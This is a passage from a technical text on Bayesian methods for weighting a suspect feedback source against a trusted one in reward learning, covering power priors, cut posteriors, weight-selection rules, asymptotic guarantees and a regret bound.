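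Kock and colleagues also analysed US stock-market volatility and corporate bond yields from 2022 to mid-2025. Their optimiser set γ to 1.00 for volatility, 0.61 for yields on the safest bonds and 0.00 for yields on riskier ones. The worse a fitted distribution matched the data, the lower its γ. The resulting posterior showed a strongly asymmetric relation between volatility and yields, as the raw data did, whereas the full posterior showed almost no asymmetry.

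Carmona and Nicholls suggest using the selected γ to measure how well a module fits, with 1 meaning no evidence of a problem. That worked for the bond data, but Kock and colleagues' other results make it look unreliable. If a module's model is correct, its γ_j has almost no effect in large samples, so the data can't determine it. In their simulation, the error in the copula was nearly the same for every value of the correct marginal's γ_j, as long as the wrong marginal's γ_j was below about 0.5. A learner that selected γ = 0.3 for its ratings could not conclude from that alone that the ratings were unreliable.

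## How the weight is chosen

The best tempering weight depends on how large the suspect source's bias is compared with its random error. Suppose the suspect source's own estimate of θ has a sampling variance of s² and a bias of Δ, while the trusted source's estimate is unbiased with a variance of s1². With a flat prior, the posterior mean is a weighted average of the two estimates. If the suspect estimate gets a share w, the expected squared error is

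(1 − w)² · s1² + w² · (s² + Δ²).

This is smallest when w / (1 − w) = s1² / (s² + Δ²). Tempering gives w / (1 − w) = η · s1² / s², so the best weight is

η = s² / (s² + Δ²).

The trusted source's variance cancels, so the best η doesn't depend on how much trusted data the learner has. In the running example, s² is 0.01 and the bias Δ is 1, which gives η = 1/101, or about 0.0099, as in Reznik's analysis. A bias of 0.1 would give η = 0.5.

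The learner doesn't know Δ and can estimate it only from the disagreement between the two sources. If their estimates differ by D, then D² is on average Δ² + s² + s1², since both random errors contribute to D. In the running example D = 1, so the estimate of Δ² is 1 − 0.05 = 0.95 and the estimated weight is 0.01/0.96 ≈ 0.0104.

That is almost exactly right, but D is only one noisy measurement of the bias. If the true bias were 0.3, the best η would be 0.1, but D would vary with a standard deviation of 0.22, and in 36% of repetitions it would be small enough to make the estimated weight 1. The table compares the root mean squared error in θ over many repetitions.

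| True bias of the corrections | Comparisons only | Best η, if the bias were known | η estimated from the disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.21 |

Estimating the weight helps when the bias is small but otherwise does slightly worse than ignoring the corrections. A learner would do better if it could measure the disagreement many times, for example on many reward weights with biases of similar size.

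### Why an ordinary prior on the weight fails

A Bayesian might treat η as one more unknown, give it a prior and infer it together with θ:

p(η | D1, D2) ∝ p(η) · ∫ p(θ) · p(D1 | θ) · p(D2 | θ)^η dθ.

For the power prior, Ibrahim and Chen originally proposed choosing the η that maximizes the integral of the tempered likelihood over the prior on θ. This does not work when the data are choices. A choice has a probability of at most 1, so raising that probability to a higher power never increases it. This is true at every θ, so the integral is always largest at η = 0, whatever people chose.

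Suppose people in the suspect source picked option A in 80 of 100 comparisons, and the trusted source has enough data to fix the reward difference at 1.39, which is also the suspect source's estimate. Even with this perfect agreement, the suspect likelihood at that value is 0.8⁸⁰ · 0.2²⁰, or about e⁻⁵⁰. A uniform prior on the weight η therefore gives a posterior proportional to e^(−50η), with a mean of 0.02, so 100 good comparisons count as two.

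*Normalized Power Prior Bayesian Analysis* (Ye, Han and colleagues, 2022) points out a related fault: the result depends on constants that carry no information about θ. If the learner in this example records only the total of 80 and not the order of the answers, the likelihood gains a factor of about 5 × 10²⁰. The mean of η then rises from 0.02 to 0.32, though the evidence about the reward is the same.

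The normalised power prior, which Duan and co-workers proposed in 2006, removes both faults. It divides the tempered suspect likelihood by

C(η) = ∫ p(θ) · p(D2 | θ)^η dθ.

Any constant factor now cancels, and the suspect data alone can no longer change the distribution of η. With p_η(θ | D2) for the tempered posterior based on the suspect source alone, the result is

p(η | D1, D2) ∝ p(η) · ∫ p(D1 | θ) · p_η(θ | D2) dθ.

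The integral is the probability of the trusted comparisons given the suspect corrections, after the corrections are discounted. A weight therefore scores well if the discounted corrections predict the comparisons.

For two normal sources, *Normalized power priors always discount historical data* (Pawel, Aust and colleagues, 2022) gives this score as a normal density with variance s1² + s²/η, evaluated at the difference between the two estimates. In the running example the difference is 1, and a normal density at distance 1 from its centre is highest when its variance is 1. Solving 0.04 + 0.01/η = 1 gives η = 0.0104, the same as the estimate from the disagreement. Full weight scores about 3,000 times lower, but the peak is broad, and η = 0.05 still has 42% of the maximum score. Using the peak value gives θ a mean of 0.04. Averaging over η with a uniform prior gives about 0.15, because the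 larger weights in the tail raise the mean.

Agreement between the sources raises η much less than conflict lowers it. Pawel and colleagues analysed two drug trials with nearly identical results (log risk ratios of 0.15 and 0.16, each with a standard error of 0.06), and the distribution of η barely moved from its uniform prior. They proved that even with perfect agreement and unlimited data, the mean of η rises only from 0.5 to 0.6. They suggest this happens because two data sets, however large, supply only two observations about how much data sets differ. Choosing the η with the highest score, instead of averaging over η, allows full pooling.

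According to *ANPP* (2024), the distribution of η shrinks to zero as both samples grow if there is any discrepancy between them. This is correct for the running example. With four times as much data from both sources, the peak falls to 0.0025, so the corrections still count as about one answer, as they do under the best weight. But *Optimal Priors for the Discounting Parameter of the Normalized Power Prior* (2023) cites simulations in which the method discounted large data sets more than the analyst would want.

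A reward learner usually has to compute C(η) numerically. Ye and colleagues use the identity

log C(η) = ∫ E_t[log p(D2 | θ)] dt, for t from 0 to η,

where E_t is the average over the tempered posterior with weight t. The learner samples from that posterior at a grid of weights, with more of them near zero, and interpolates. It also needs a proper prior for θ, meaning one that integrates to 1. If everyone in the suspect source picked option A, a flat prior would make C(η) infinite.

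### Scoring predictions

Carmona and Nicholls argue that the weight corrects Bayesian inference from outside, so the analyst should choose it by an external criterion. Theirs is the expected log predictive density,

E[log p_η(new data | D1, D2)],

where the expectation is over the true process that generates data. Since nobody knows that process, Carmona and Nicholls estimate the score at a grid of weights. Leave-one-out cross-validation does this by predicting each answer from all the others. A cheaper approximation, the widely applicable information criterion (WAIC), scores the data already used in the fit and subtracts a penalty for overfitting, so it needs only one fit per weight.

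Carmona and Nicholls score predictions of the data from both modules, which is reasonable when the goal is to predict both. In reward learning, the goal is to estimate θ, and scoring the suspect data favors agreement with the suspect source. The table gives the weight with the best leave-one-out score in the running example, assuming that the answers from each source have a sample variance of 1.

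| Answers that count towards the score | Best η between 0 and 1 | Estimate of θ |
|---|---|---|
| All 125, equally | 1 | 0.80 |
| Average of each source, equally | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| The 25 comparisons only | 0.010 | 0.04 |

The score must therefore come from trusted answers, and a learner with few of them can't measure it precisely. Suppose it uses 25 fresh comparisons to decide between η = 0.01 and η = 0.1. The better weight's total log score is higher by 1.0 on average, but the difference has a standard deviation of 1.2, so the learner would choose the worse weight about one time in five. Some reward learners have calibrated on tasks with known rewards or used a separate judge to detect bias, as a later section describes.

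Trusted answers also cover only some situations. If no comparison involves a flowerbed, a score based on comparisons can't show how much to trust the corrections about flowerbeds.

SafeBayes, a method by Grünwald and co-workers, scores predictions in sequence. It picks the η that minimises

Σ E_η,i−1[−log p(y_i | θ)],

where the sum runs over the answers and the expectation is over the tempered posterior based on answers 1 to i − 1. It averages the loss over θ instead of first averaging the predicted probabilities. Without this change, a spread of poor parameter values could score well because their mixture imitates a distribution outside the model. The aim is a weight small enough for the posterior to concentrate on the best value the model contains. De Heide and colleagues used SafeBayes in their wavy-curve example.

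SafeBayes applied to the corrections alone would search for the θ that best explains them, which is 1. A reward learner could instead start from the tempered corrections and compute the sum over the comparisons. In the running example, that sum is on average lowest at η ≈ 0.024, which gives an estimate of 0.09. This weight is higher than the best one because the first few predictions depend almost entirely on the corrections, and a very small η makes those predictions too vague.

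Lee and colleagues give η a prior and update it on calibration data, which the learner holds back from the main fit. Lee and colleagues offer two scores for J calibration answers y1, …, yJ and training data x:

pooled score = ∫ p(y1, …, yJ | θ) · p_η(θ | x) dθ,

product score = Π ∫ p(yj | θ) · p_η(θ | x) dθ.

The pooled score treats all the answers as evidence about one unknown θ and favours a posterior that covers the pseudo-true value. If the corrections are the training data and the comparisons are the calibration data, the pooled score is the normalised power prior again. The product score predicts each answer separately and favours good predictions. As J grows, the product score usually narrows η to one value, whereas the pooled score leaves η uncertain.

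In their experiments on two-module models, Lee and colleagues calibrated only on the trusted module, which suits a reward learner. The best weight is often exactly 0, which gives the cut posterior. After choosing η, they refit on all the data, assuming the same weight remains suitable. In the running example, this assumption is safe if the learner held out only comparisons, because the best η doesn't depend on how many there are. If the learner also held out half the corrections, the chosen η would be about twice the best value for the full data set.

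### Matching the width of the posterior

Another family of rules tries to make the posterior as wide as the estimate's actual variation from sample to sample. Let J now be the average curvature of the log loss for one answer at the best-fitting θ, and let K be the average squared slope there. With n answers, the tempered posterior has a variance of about 1/(nηJ), while the estimate itself varies across samples with variance K/(nJ²). The two are equal when

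η = J / K.

If the model is correct, J = K and so η = 1. If a normal model assumes a noise variance of σ² and the true variance is σ*², then J/K = σ²/σ*².

This does not help in the running example, because these rules respond only to scatter, and a shared bias shifts the estimate without adding scatter. The corrections have a standard deviation of 1, as their model assumes, so J/K = 1 and the estimate stays at 0.8. Treating all 125 answers as one sample gives J/K = 0.86, because the comparisons lie unexpectedly far from 0.8. Applying that weight to both sources raises the posterior's standard deviation from 0.089 to 0.096 and leaves the mean unchanged.

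These rules are more useful when the learner has misjudged the scatter in the suspect source's feedback. They could also help in the second stage of a cut, by giving the source parameters an interval that reflects their actual uncertainty. The rules differ in how they estimate the width and in how they handle a θ with several components, where J and K become matrices.

Lyddon and co-workers (2019) match information, the inverse of variance, and use

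η = tr(J K⁻¹ J) / tr(J),

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Holmes and Walker (2017) match a different quantity, the expected information gained in moving from the prior to the posterior. They measure the gain for an answer y by

G(y) = ∫ |slope of log p(y | θ)|² p(θ) dθ,

which tempering multiplies by η². Their weight is therefore the square root of the average G that the fitted model predicts, divided by the average G in the actual data. In the normal model this gives

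η = √[(σ² + c) / (σ*² + c)],

where c is the prior's average squared distance from the estimate. Even with c = 0 this is σ/σ*, not the required σ²/σ*², and a vague prior pushes it towards 1.

Syring and Martin (2019) choose η by calibrating coverage directly. Their algorithm generates many bootstrap samples, each a data set of the original size made by drawing answers at random with replacement. It computes a 95% posterior interval from each sample and checks whether the interval contains the estimate from the original data. It lowers η if fewer than 95% of the intervals do and raises η if more do. Bootstrap samples of the corrections have the same bias as the original corrections, so the resulting interval covers the biased value 95% of the time.

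Two rules from 2026 make this kind of calibration cheaper. Onizuka (2026), in *Learning rate selection via weighted Fisher divergence*, compares the slopes of two log densities, those of the tempered posterior and of the estimate's sampling distribution, both in their large-sample normal form. The weight that minimises the average squared difference is

η = tr(JM) / tr(KM),

where the matrix M determines how much each direction counts. If M is the identity matrix, the result is tr(J)/tr(K), which is never larger than Lyddon and co-workers' weight. With M = J⁻¹ it is the weight that minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions. In one dimension all these versions reduce to J/K.

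With several reward weights, there may be no single η that is right for all of them. Suppose a source informs two reward weights, J is the identity matrix, and K has diagonal entries 1 and 4. The right η is then 1 for the first reward weight and 0.25 for the second. Lyddon and co-workers' formula gives 0.625, and Onizuka's with the identity matrix gives 0.4. The nominal 95% interval for the second reward weight would cover its target 79% of the time with Lyddon and co-workers' η and 88% with Onizuka's. The interval for the first would be too wide under both.

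Tanaka (2026), in *Learning Rate Selection for Generalized Posteriors via Infinitesimal-Jackknife Variance Matching*, avoids this compromise by calibrating one chosen quantity g(θ). A reward learner could choose the difference in reward between the two plans it is deciding between. The method works as follows:

1. Fit the posterior with a trial weight η and compute U, the posterior variance of g.
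2. For each answer i, compute the posterior covariance c_i between g and that answer's loss. This measures how much g would move if the answer counted slightly more.
3. Compute W = η² · Σ (c_i − c̄)², where c̄ is the average of the c_i. W estimates how much the posterior mean of g would vary between samples.
4. Multiply η by U/W and fit the posterior once more.

This method takes two posterior fits, whereas Syring and Martin's algorithm took a median of roughly 1,000 to 10,000 in Tanaka's experiments, depending on the design. Coverage was generally close to 95%, but it fell below that in small samples for quantile estimation.

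Tanaka's method also extends to clustered data, which is useful because reward learners often get many answers from each person. Suppose the 100 corrections come from ten people whose personal biases average zero but vary with a standard deviation of 0.5. Treating the corrections as independent gives a weight of about 0.8. Treating each person as a unit gives about 0.29, because a person's bias doesn't average out over their own corrections. If all ten people share a further bias of 1, neither weight accounts for it.

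### Checking simulated data against real data

Zafar and Nicholls needed a cheap rule for a model of how word meanings change over time, which was very slow to fit. Zafar and Nicholls (2024), in *Exploring Learning Rate Selection in Generalised Bayesian Inference using Posterior Predictive Checks*, simulate data sets from the fitted model and compare them with the real one. They compute

p(η) = P[log p(simulated data | θ) < log p(real data | θ̄)],

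where θ is a draw from the tempered posterior, the simulated data come from the untempered model at that θ, and θ̄ is the posterior mean. An overfitted model fits the real data suspiciously well, so p(η) is close to 1. With too small an η, it fits them too badly and p(η) is close to 0. The rule takes the smallest η at which p(η) is at least 0.1. It improved prediction in every example they studied, but they describe the work as exploratory and warn that it is easy to construct cases where the rule fails.

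Le (2026), in *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?*, proved that the rule fails even for linear regression with normal noise. If the noise variance is known and the prior is flat, p(η) is the same for every η. Tempering doesn't move the posterior mean, so the fit to the real data stays the same, and the fit of each simulated data set to the θ that produced it doesn't depend on θ. For the corrections alone, with a sample variance of 1, p(η) is about 0.51 at every weight, so the rule returns the smallest weight on the list.

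When the noise variance is unknown and has the standard uninformative prior, p(η) does vary with η, but it otherwise depends only on the number of observations and coefficients, so the analyst could work out the chosen weight before collecting any data. In Le's simulations with 80 observations, the rule always gave the smallest weight, 0.1. Its 90% prediction intervals contained 97–99% of new observations and were 1.5 to 1.9 times as wide as those from held-out selection.

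Le notes that this result does not hold under an informative prior, which the comparisons supply in reward learning. But the rule then has another problem, because its check requires a good fit to the suspect data, and the learner should be willing to give up that fit. In the running example, a small η keeps the estimate near 0, where the corrections fit badly, so the check rejects the weight. The smallest weight it accepts is 0.32, which gives an estimate of 0.56 and a 95% interval of 0.30 to 0.82.

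A learner could instead run the check on the comparisons and use the largest weight that passes. But with only 25 comparisons, every weight up to 0.45 would pass. Chakraborty and colleagues' rule, described earlier, has a more suitable aim, which is to detect conflict with the cut posterior.

### How the rules perform

*A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (Wu and Martin, 2020) tested SafeBayes, the two information-matching rules and Syring and Martin's coverage calibration on simulated data. The first test used a normal model with the right mean but the wrong variance, where the ideal weight was σ²/σ*², the model's variance divided by the true variance. All four rules did well when the error in the variance was mild. As the error grew, the intervals from SafeBayes and Holmes and Walker's rule had far too little coverage, while coverage for the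 other two stayed at 95%.

In linear regression, the rules again differed mainly when the misspecification was severe. When the noise level depended on one of the predictors, only coverage calibration reached 95% coverage in the most extreme settings. The mean squared error of the estimates was about the same under every rule, as expected with only one source. Heavy-tailed noise caused few problems for any of the rules.

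The logistic regression results matter more for reward learning, because the Bradley–Terry model is a form of logistic regression. Wu and Martin estimated the improvement in a medical measurement at which patients start to feel better. Their model assumed a logistic response curve, but the real curve had a different shape. Coverage under a mild mismatch was reasonable at first but fell as the sample grew, and every rule did badly when the mismatch was larger. The wrong curve shifts the estimate of the threshold, and changing the posterior's width can't correct that shift once there is enough data.

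Wu and Martin got better results when they replaced the logistic likelihood with a loss that counts how often a threshold misclassifies patients. The best threshold under this loss is the one they wanted to estimate. Coverage calibration then reached 95% at every sample size, though SafeBayes chose weights that were too large. Changing the loss would not remove the shared bias in the running example, where the density power loss and log loss both give an estimate of 1 from the corrections alone.

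Data-driven weights can also behave strangely as the sample grows. In *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering*, Ray, Avella Medina and Rush (2026) simulated linear regressions with three predictors. In the misspecified version, the fitted model left out the predictor with the largest effect. They repeated each experiment up to 1,000 times at sample sizes of 100, 1,000 and 5,000, and allowed weights above 1 for every weight-selection rule except SafeBayes.

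| Rule | Correct model | Predictor left out |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out squared error | Settles on a constant | Settles on a constant |
| SafeBayes | Settles on a constant | Settles on a constant |
| Leave-one-out log predictive density | About half infinite, the rest shrinking like n^(−0.63) | Shrinks like n^(−1.04) |
| Squared error on a held-out 30% | About half infinite, the rest shrinking like n^(−0.63) | About half infinite, the rest shrinking like n^(−0.61) |

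An infinite weight means ignoring the prior and using the best-fitting value. It probably appears in about half the runs because it is a matter of chance whether pulling the estimate towards the prior brings it closer to the test data. If a reward learner capped η at 1, the weight would instead jump between 1 and a small value. Two developers who applied the same rule to fresh samples from the same people could reach opposite conclusions about a source.

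The weight that shrinks like 1/n probably has a different cause. Leaving out the predictor raises the real noise variance from 1 to 2, but the model still uses 1, so its predictions would be too narrow if the coefficients were known exactly. A weight near 1/n keeps the coefficients uncertain however much data arrive, and that uncertainty makes the predictions about as wide as they should be. This improves the predictive score, but if a reward learner tuned its weight this way, its uncertainty about θ would never go away. The limit theorems in the next section also do not cover such weights.

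In the running example, the best η also falls like 1/n as corrections accumulate, but because of bias. Ray and colleagues did not test that case in their simulations, because they drew the missing predictor independently of the others. Leaving it out therefore added noise without biasing the remaining coefficients.

The pattern also changed with real data. Ray and colleagues took repeated subsamples from a 1988 survey of 28,155 American men and predicted wages from education, experience and ethnicity, using models with and without some of the terms. All the rules gave large weights. The SafeBayes weight stayed close to 1, and the leave-one-out log predictive density gave an infinite weight for every version of the model, including those with a term missing. A weight near or above 1 is therefore weak evidence that a model is sound.

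## Which guarantees carry over to a reward learner

Most theorems about tempered and cut posteriors describe how the posterior behaves as data accumulate: which value it concentrates on, how wide it is, and how often its intervals contain that value. Reward learning also needs a separate bound on how much reward the learner loses when a suspect source shifts its estimate. The assumptions behind that bound often fail in reward learning.

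### How small the weight can get

Ray and colleagues analyse a single data set of n observations, with the whole likelihood raised to the power η. Earlier work had covered a constant η. They prove that if η shrinks towards zero but stays much larger than 1/n, the posterior approaches a normal distribution centred on the maximum-likelihood estimate, with covariance J⁻¹/(ηn), where J is again the average curvature of the log loss. The theorem assumes a fixed number of parameters and a unique maximum-likelihood estimate that converges to the pseudo-true value. It also assumes that the prior is positive and continuous at that value, and that the log-likelihood is nearly quadratic close to it and falls away far from it. η may depend on the data, provided it approaches some non-random sequence.

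The normal limit can fail when η is on the order of 1/n, because the data then count for at most a fixed number of answers and the prior continues to affect the posterior. Suppose people pick option A 90% of the time and the learner starts with a uniform prior on that percentage. With η = 10/n, the posterior approaches a Beta(10, 2) distribution as n grows, which is skewed and has a mean of 83%. Some of the selection rules in the previous section chose weights of this size.

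The posterior mean needs a larger weight. Ray and colleagues show that it differs from the maximum-likelihood estimate by an amount of order 1/(ηn), while the estimate's sampling error is of order 1/√n. The difference is negligible relative to the sampling error only if η is much larger than 1/√n. For example, in a normal model with a noise standard deviation of 1, a standard normal prior, 10,000 observations and an estimate of 1, the sampling error is 0.01. At η = 0.001, the observations count as only ten, and the prior pulls the posterior mean down by 0.09, nine times the sampling error. Ray and colleagues found the same threshold in simulations of logistic regression. As n increased, the difference relative to the sampling error grew when η fell like n^(−3/4), stayed constant at n^(−1/2) and shrank toward zero at n^(−1/4).

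In a reward learner with two sources, the weight η applies only to the suspect likelihood. The comparisons supply curvature at any η, so the normal limit holds even when η is tiny. However, the corrections can bias the estimate by more than its own uncertainty. In the running example, the bias is roughly ηn2/n1 for small η, and the comparisons' standard error is 1/√n1. The bias is therefore negligible only if ηn2 is much smaller than √n1. With 25 comparisons and 100 corrections, η has to be well below 0.05. If both samples grow in proportion, η must fall faster than 1/√n. Ray and colleagues' condition instead keeps η from falling too fast, because their tempered data have to overwhelm a prior, whereas here the corrections must not overwhelm the comparisons.

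### Limits centred on the wrong value

All these limits centre on the pseudo-true value, which in the running example at η = 0.1 is 0.286, not the true 0.

Besides having the wrong width, which the width-matching rules in the previous section try to correct, a posterior under a wrong model can fail to concentrate on the pseudo-true value at all. In a review of such limits, Bochkina (2022), in *Bernstein–von Mises theorem and misspecified models*, describes simulations in which it settled on a mixture of parameter values that came closer to the true distribution than any single value did. A condition that helps to rule this out is

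E[(p(y | θ) / p(y | θ*))^η] ≤ 1 for every θ,

where θ* is the pseudo-true value and the expectation is over real data. If the condition holds for one η, it holds for every smaller one, which is an argument for tempering even with a single source. For a normal model with an assumed noise variance of 1 and a true variance of σ*², it holds when η is at most 1/σ*². That is also the weight J/K that corrects the posterior's width.

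With several reward weights, one η usually cannot correct the width in every direction. Frazier, Drovandi and Kohn (2023), in *Calibrated Generalized Bayesian Inference*, avoid the problem by changing the loss. Their loss measures how far the average slope m(θ) of the original loss is from zero, relative to W(θ), the variance of the slopes across observations:

½ log |W(θ)| + (n/2) · m(θ)ᵀ W(θ)⁻¹ m(θ).

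Near the estimate, m(θ) is about J times the distance from it, so the posterior's covariance becomes J⁻¹KJ⁻¹/n. This matches the estimate's variation between samples without any tuning. In the earlier example, where two reward weights needed η = 1 and η = 0.25, this loss gives the posterior the right width for both. Frazier and colleagues prove calibration for a fixed number of parameters and a unique minimiser, and they tried the method with up to twenty parameters. Under this method, updating in batches no longer gives the same posterior as updating on all the data at once. The method keeps the original pseudo-true value, so it does not remove a shared bias.

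### Intervals that stop shrinking

Another option is to leave the interval centred on the wrong value but stop it from shrinking around that value. *The Well-Tempered Likelihood* (Nachman and Thaler, 2026) divides the log-likelihood ratio by a measure of misfit g, which is tempering with η = 1/g. In the simplest version, g is the chi-squared statistic per degree of freedom at the best-fitting value, with a minimum of 1. If the model is right, g stays near 1 and little changes, but g grows in proportion to n when the model is wrong in a way the statistic can detect, so the effective sample size n/g levels off.

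In the first test, the model assumed a standard deviation of 1, but the data had a standard deviation of 1.3. The half-width of the 68% interval levelled off at about 0.084, as if there were only 140 observations. The second test estimated the strong coupling constant from particle physics, using simulated collisions. Two other settings in the fitted model were wrong, which biased the estimate to 0.156 when the truth was 0.160. The ordinary interval narrowed around the wrong value, but the tempered interval still contained the truth at 25,000 events, because tempering gave them the weight of only about 480.

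Dividing by g does not move the estimate, and Nachman and Thaler note that the interval can still miss the truth too often if the bias is large. The running example is a borderline case. Treating the two sources' estimates as conflicting measurements of θ gives a chi-squared statistic of 20 on one degree of freedom, which raises the standard deviation from 0.089 to 0.4. The 95% interval becomes 0.02 to 1.58 and only just excludes 0. Collecting more data from both sources in the same proportion does not change this interval.

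The true value lies two of these widened standard deviations from the centre. That distance is the ratio of the sources' own standard deviations, 0.2 and 0.1, and in large samples it does not depend on the size of the bias. The interval therefore contains the true value only if the suspect source is less than about 3.8 times as precise as the trusted one. The method would detect nothing if it were applied to the corrections alone, because they fit their own model perfectly.

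### What the theorems promise for a cut

Cutting changes where the posterior is centred. *Posterior risk of modular and semi-modular Bayesian inference* proves that if only the second module is wrong, the cut posterior for θ concentrates on the true value as the data grow. If the full model's pseudo-true value differs from the true value, the probability that the full posterior puts near the true value goes to zero. The proof assumes independent, identically distributed data and the usual regularity conditions.

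In that theorem the error in the second module stays fixed as the data grow, so enough data will reveal it. To study cases where nobody can tell whether the module is wrong, Frazier and Nott also let the error shrink like 1/√n, which keeps the bias about as large as the standard error. The cut's estimate of θ then has no bias in the limit. The full posterior has less variance but an unknown bias, and only the cut's intervals for θ have the right coverage.

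In the running example, a bias too small to notice can still make an interval unreliable. The table gives results from many repetitions of the version without a bias parameter, each with fresh data.

| True bias of the corrections | Chance that a 5% test detects the disagreement | Coverage of 95% interval: cut | η = 0.1 | Full weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 95% | 98% | 95% |
| 0.1 | 7% | 95% | 97% | 85% |
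| 0.3 | 27% | 95% | 95% | 23% |
| 1 | 99% | 95% | 62% | 0% |

With a bias of 0.3, a learner that pooled the sources whenever a test found no conflict would usually pool them, and its interval would usually miss the true value. Tempering at η = 0.1 does well here because it makes the interval wider than the estimate's actual variation requires, so the interval can still contain the true value when the bias is small.

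The guarantees are weaker for the source parameters b. Pompe, Kasprzak and Jacob (2021), in *Asymptotics of cut distributions and robust modular inference using Posterior Bootstrap*, prove that the joint cut posterior of θ and b approaches a normal distribution centred on the estimate obtained by fitting θ first and then b. The intervals for θ have the right coverage if J = K in the trusted module. Correct coverage for b also requires J = K in the suspect module and independence between the two data sets. Even then, the intervals cover the b that fits best given θ, which is the real bias only if the suspect model has the right form.

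The result also holds for samples of different sizes, provided the sizes grow in proportion. In the running example, with a flat prior on the corrections' bias b, the result gives b a variance of 1/100 + 1/25. Most of that variance is the 1/25 term, which comes from having so few comparisons.

Pompe and colleagues measured coverage on 1,000 simulated data sets, each with 1,000 pairs of observations. When the errors in the two modules were independent and had the assumed variance, the cut posterior's 95% intervals covered θ 95% of the time and b 93%. When the errors were correlated and the second module's noise variance was twice the assumed value, coverage stayed at 95% for θ but fell to 90% for b and 84% for θ + b. Errors are likely to be correlated when a reward learner collects comparisons and corrections from the same people. If b is the flowerbed penalty, θ + b determines what the robot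 does on a route that passes both the edge and the flowers.

Their remedy, a version of the posterior bootstrap, repeats the two-step fit many times, drawing a new random weight for each pair each time. Using the same weights in both steps captures the correlation. Coverage for θ + b in the harder case rose to 94%.

A normal approximation may also need a lot of data when there are many reward weights. For a model like the running example but with d shared parameters, Pompe and colleagues bound the error of a normal approximation by a multiple of d/√n, but only if n grows faster than about d^5.5. For d = 10, d^5.5 is already above 300,000, though the bound may be pessimistic.

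The joint normal limit can mislead even with one reward weight, because it gives b the same conditional variance at every θ. In the earlier example, where b is a rationality coefficient and people pick A 60 times out of 100, the estimate of b is 0.41 with a standard deviation of 0.20 when the reward difference is 1. Both numbers double when the difference is 0.5. Frazier and Nott therefore prove a separate normal limit for b given each θ near the trusted pseudo-true value. Their theorem requires a unique best b for each such θ, a condition that fails when the reward difference is zero. Pompe and colleagues suggest that the dependence on θ might be a smaller-order effect that vanishes in the limit, but they leave the question open.

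### When a mixture beats the cut

Frazier and Nott also prove that a partial cut can improve on a full one. Like Chakraborty and colleagues, they mix the two finished posteriors for θ, with weight γ on the full one. Their simplest rule is

γ = min(1, (V_cut − V_full) / D²),

where V_cut and V_full are the total posterior variances and D is the distance between the two posterior means. In the running example with the narrow prior on b, this gives γ = (0.04 − 0.0133)/0.444 = 0.06 and moves the mean of θ from 0 to 0.04. If the suspect module is badly wrong, D does not shrink as data accumulate, so γ goes to zero and the mixture becomes the cut.

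The theorem compares risk, meaning expected loss over repeated data sets, when the error in the second module shrinks like 1/√n. Let M be the amount by which the cut's covariance exceeds the full posterior's. For squared error, the theorem requires the trace of M to be at least twice its largest eigenvalue. The numerator of γ may then be any positive number up to

2 · (trace of M − 2 · largest eigenvalue of M).

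Under these conditions, the mixture's risk is no higher than the cut posterior's for any size of bias. It is also no higher than the full posterior's once the bias is large enough.

The numerator can be positive only with at least three reward weights, since M has no more nonzero eigenvalues than θ has components. The same restriction applies to the classical James–Stein estimators, which the method resembles. Frazier and Nott's simple rule uses the trace as the numerator, which is within the allowed range only if the trace is at least four times the largest eigenvalue. In the running example, which has one reward weight, the previous section's similar rule of estimating η from the disagreement did slightly worse than the comparisons alone at larger biases. With five reward weights, each with the example's precisions and a bias of 0.1, the mixture would reduce the total squared error of the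 estimate from 0.20 to 0.16 or less. The estimate of one particular weight can still get worse, and that weight may be the one that matters for safety.

The gain also applies only to the posterior mean. Frazier and Nott define risk as the loss averaged over the whole posterior, which penalizes a mixture of two separated curves for being wide. In the running example, the average squared distance from the truth is 0.065 under the mixture and 0.04 under the cut. If the bias is large, the mixture does worse by this measure whatever the number of weights. Frazier and Nott also warn that the mixture's intervals are not calibrated.

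The choice of loss can reverse the decision about whether to cut. In the archaeological example, Carmona and Nicholls's predictive score gave an influence of 0.82, close to full Bayes. Frazier and Nott's rule gave a full cut when it targeted the effect of settlement size, and weights from 0.2 to 1 when it targeted other parameters of the same model. A reward learner should therefore use a loss based on the decisions it has to make.

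### From a shift in θ to lost reward

A bound for a finite data set needs no limit theorem. Write L1 and L2 for the negative log-likelihoods of the trusted and suspect data. Let θ̂ be the trusted-only estimate, which minimises L1, and let θ̂_η minimise L1 + ηL2. The bound makes two assumptions:

- The trusted loss has curvature of at least μ per observation in every direction, so L1 has curvature of at least μ·n1 throughout the region that contains both estimates.
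- The loss of each suspect observation has a gradient of length at most G.

At θ̂_η the two gradients cancel, so the gradient of L1 there has length at most η·n2·G. That gradient is zero at θ̂ and grows by at least μ·n1 per unit of distance. Therefore

‖θ̂_η − θ̂‖ ≤ η·n2·G / (μ·n1).

In the running example, μ is 1. With normal noise, the gradient of a single correction can be arbitrarily large, but the proof uses only the average gradient, which is at most 1 for θ between 0 and 1. The bound is then 0.4 at η = 0.1 and 0.04 at η = 0.01, compared with actual shifts of 0.286 and 0.038.

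For Bradley–Terry comparisons, G is β times the largest difference in features between two options. Curvature is harder to guarantee because it shrinks as the reward difference grows. In the earlier example with 100 comparisons from each source and η = 0.25, no set of suspect answers could have moved the estimate by more than 0.41. The curvature within that range is at least 0.24, so the bound is 0.25/0.24, or about 1.04. The actual shift was 0.24. The bound is loose because it assumes that every suspect answer contributes a gradient of the maximum size, G, at the final estimate.

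The formula also shows how the other methods limit the shift. Capping the suspect source at α answers replaces η·n2 with at most α, so the possible shift goes to zero as trusted data accumulate, however many suspect answers arrive. The density power loss with κ = 1 reduces G for a comparison by a factor of 3.4, and a cut makes the shift zero.

To get from θ to behaviour, suppose that reward is linear in features. The expected reward of a plan π is then θ·f(π), where f(π) lists its expected feature totals, and suppose that f(π) never has length above F. Let π1 be the best plan under θ̂ and π2 the best under θ̂_η. Measured by θ̂, the learner loses

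θ̂·[f(π1) − f(π2)] = (θ̂ − θ̂_η)·[f(π1) − f(π2)] + θ̂_η·[f(π1) − f(π2)].

The last term is at most zero, because π2 is the best plan under θ̂_η. The two feature totals differ by at most 2F, so

regret measured by θ̂ ≤ 2F · ‖θ̂_η − θ̂‖ ≤ 2F · η·n2·G / (μ·n1).

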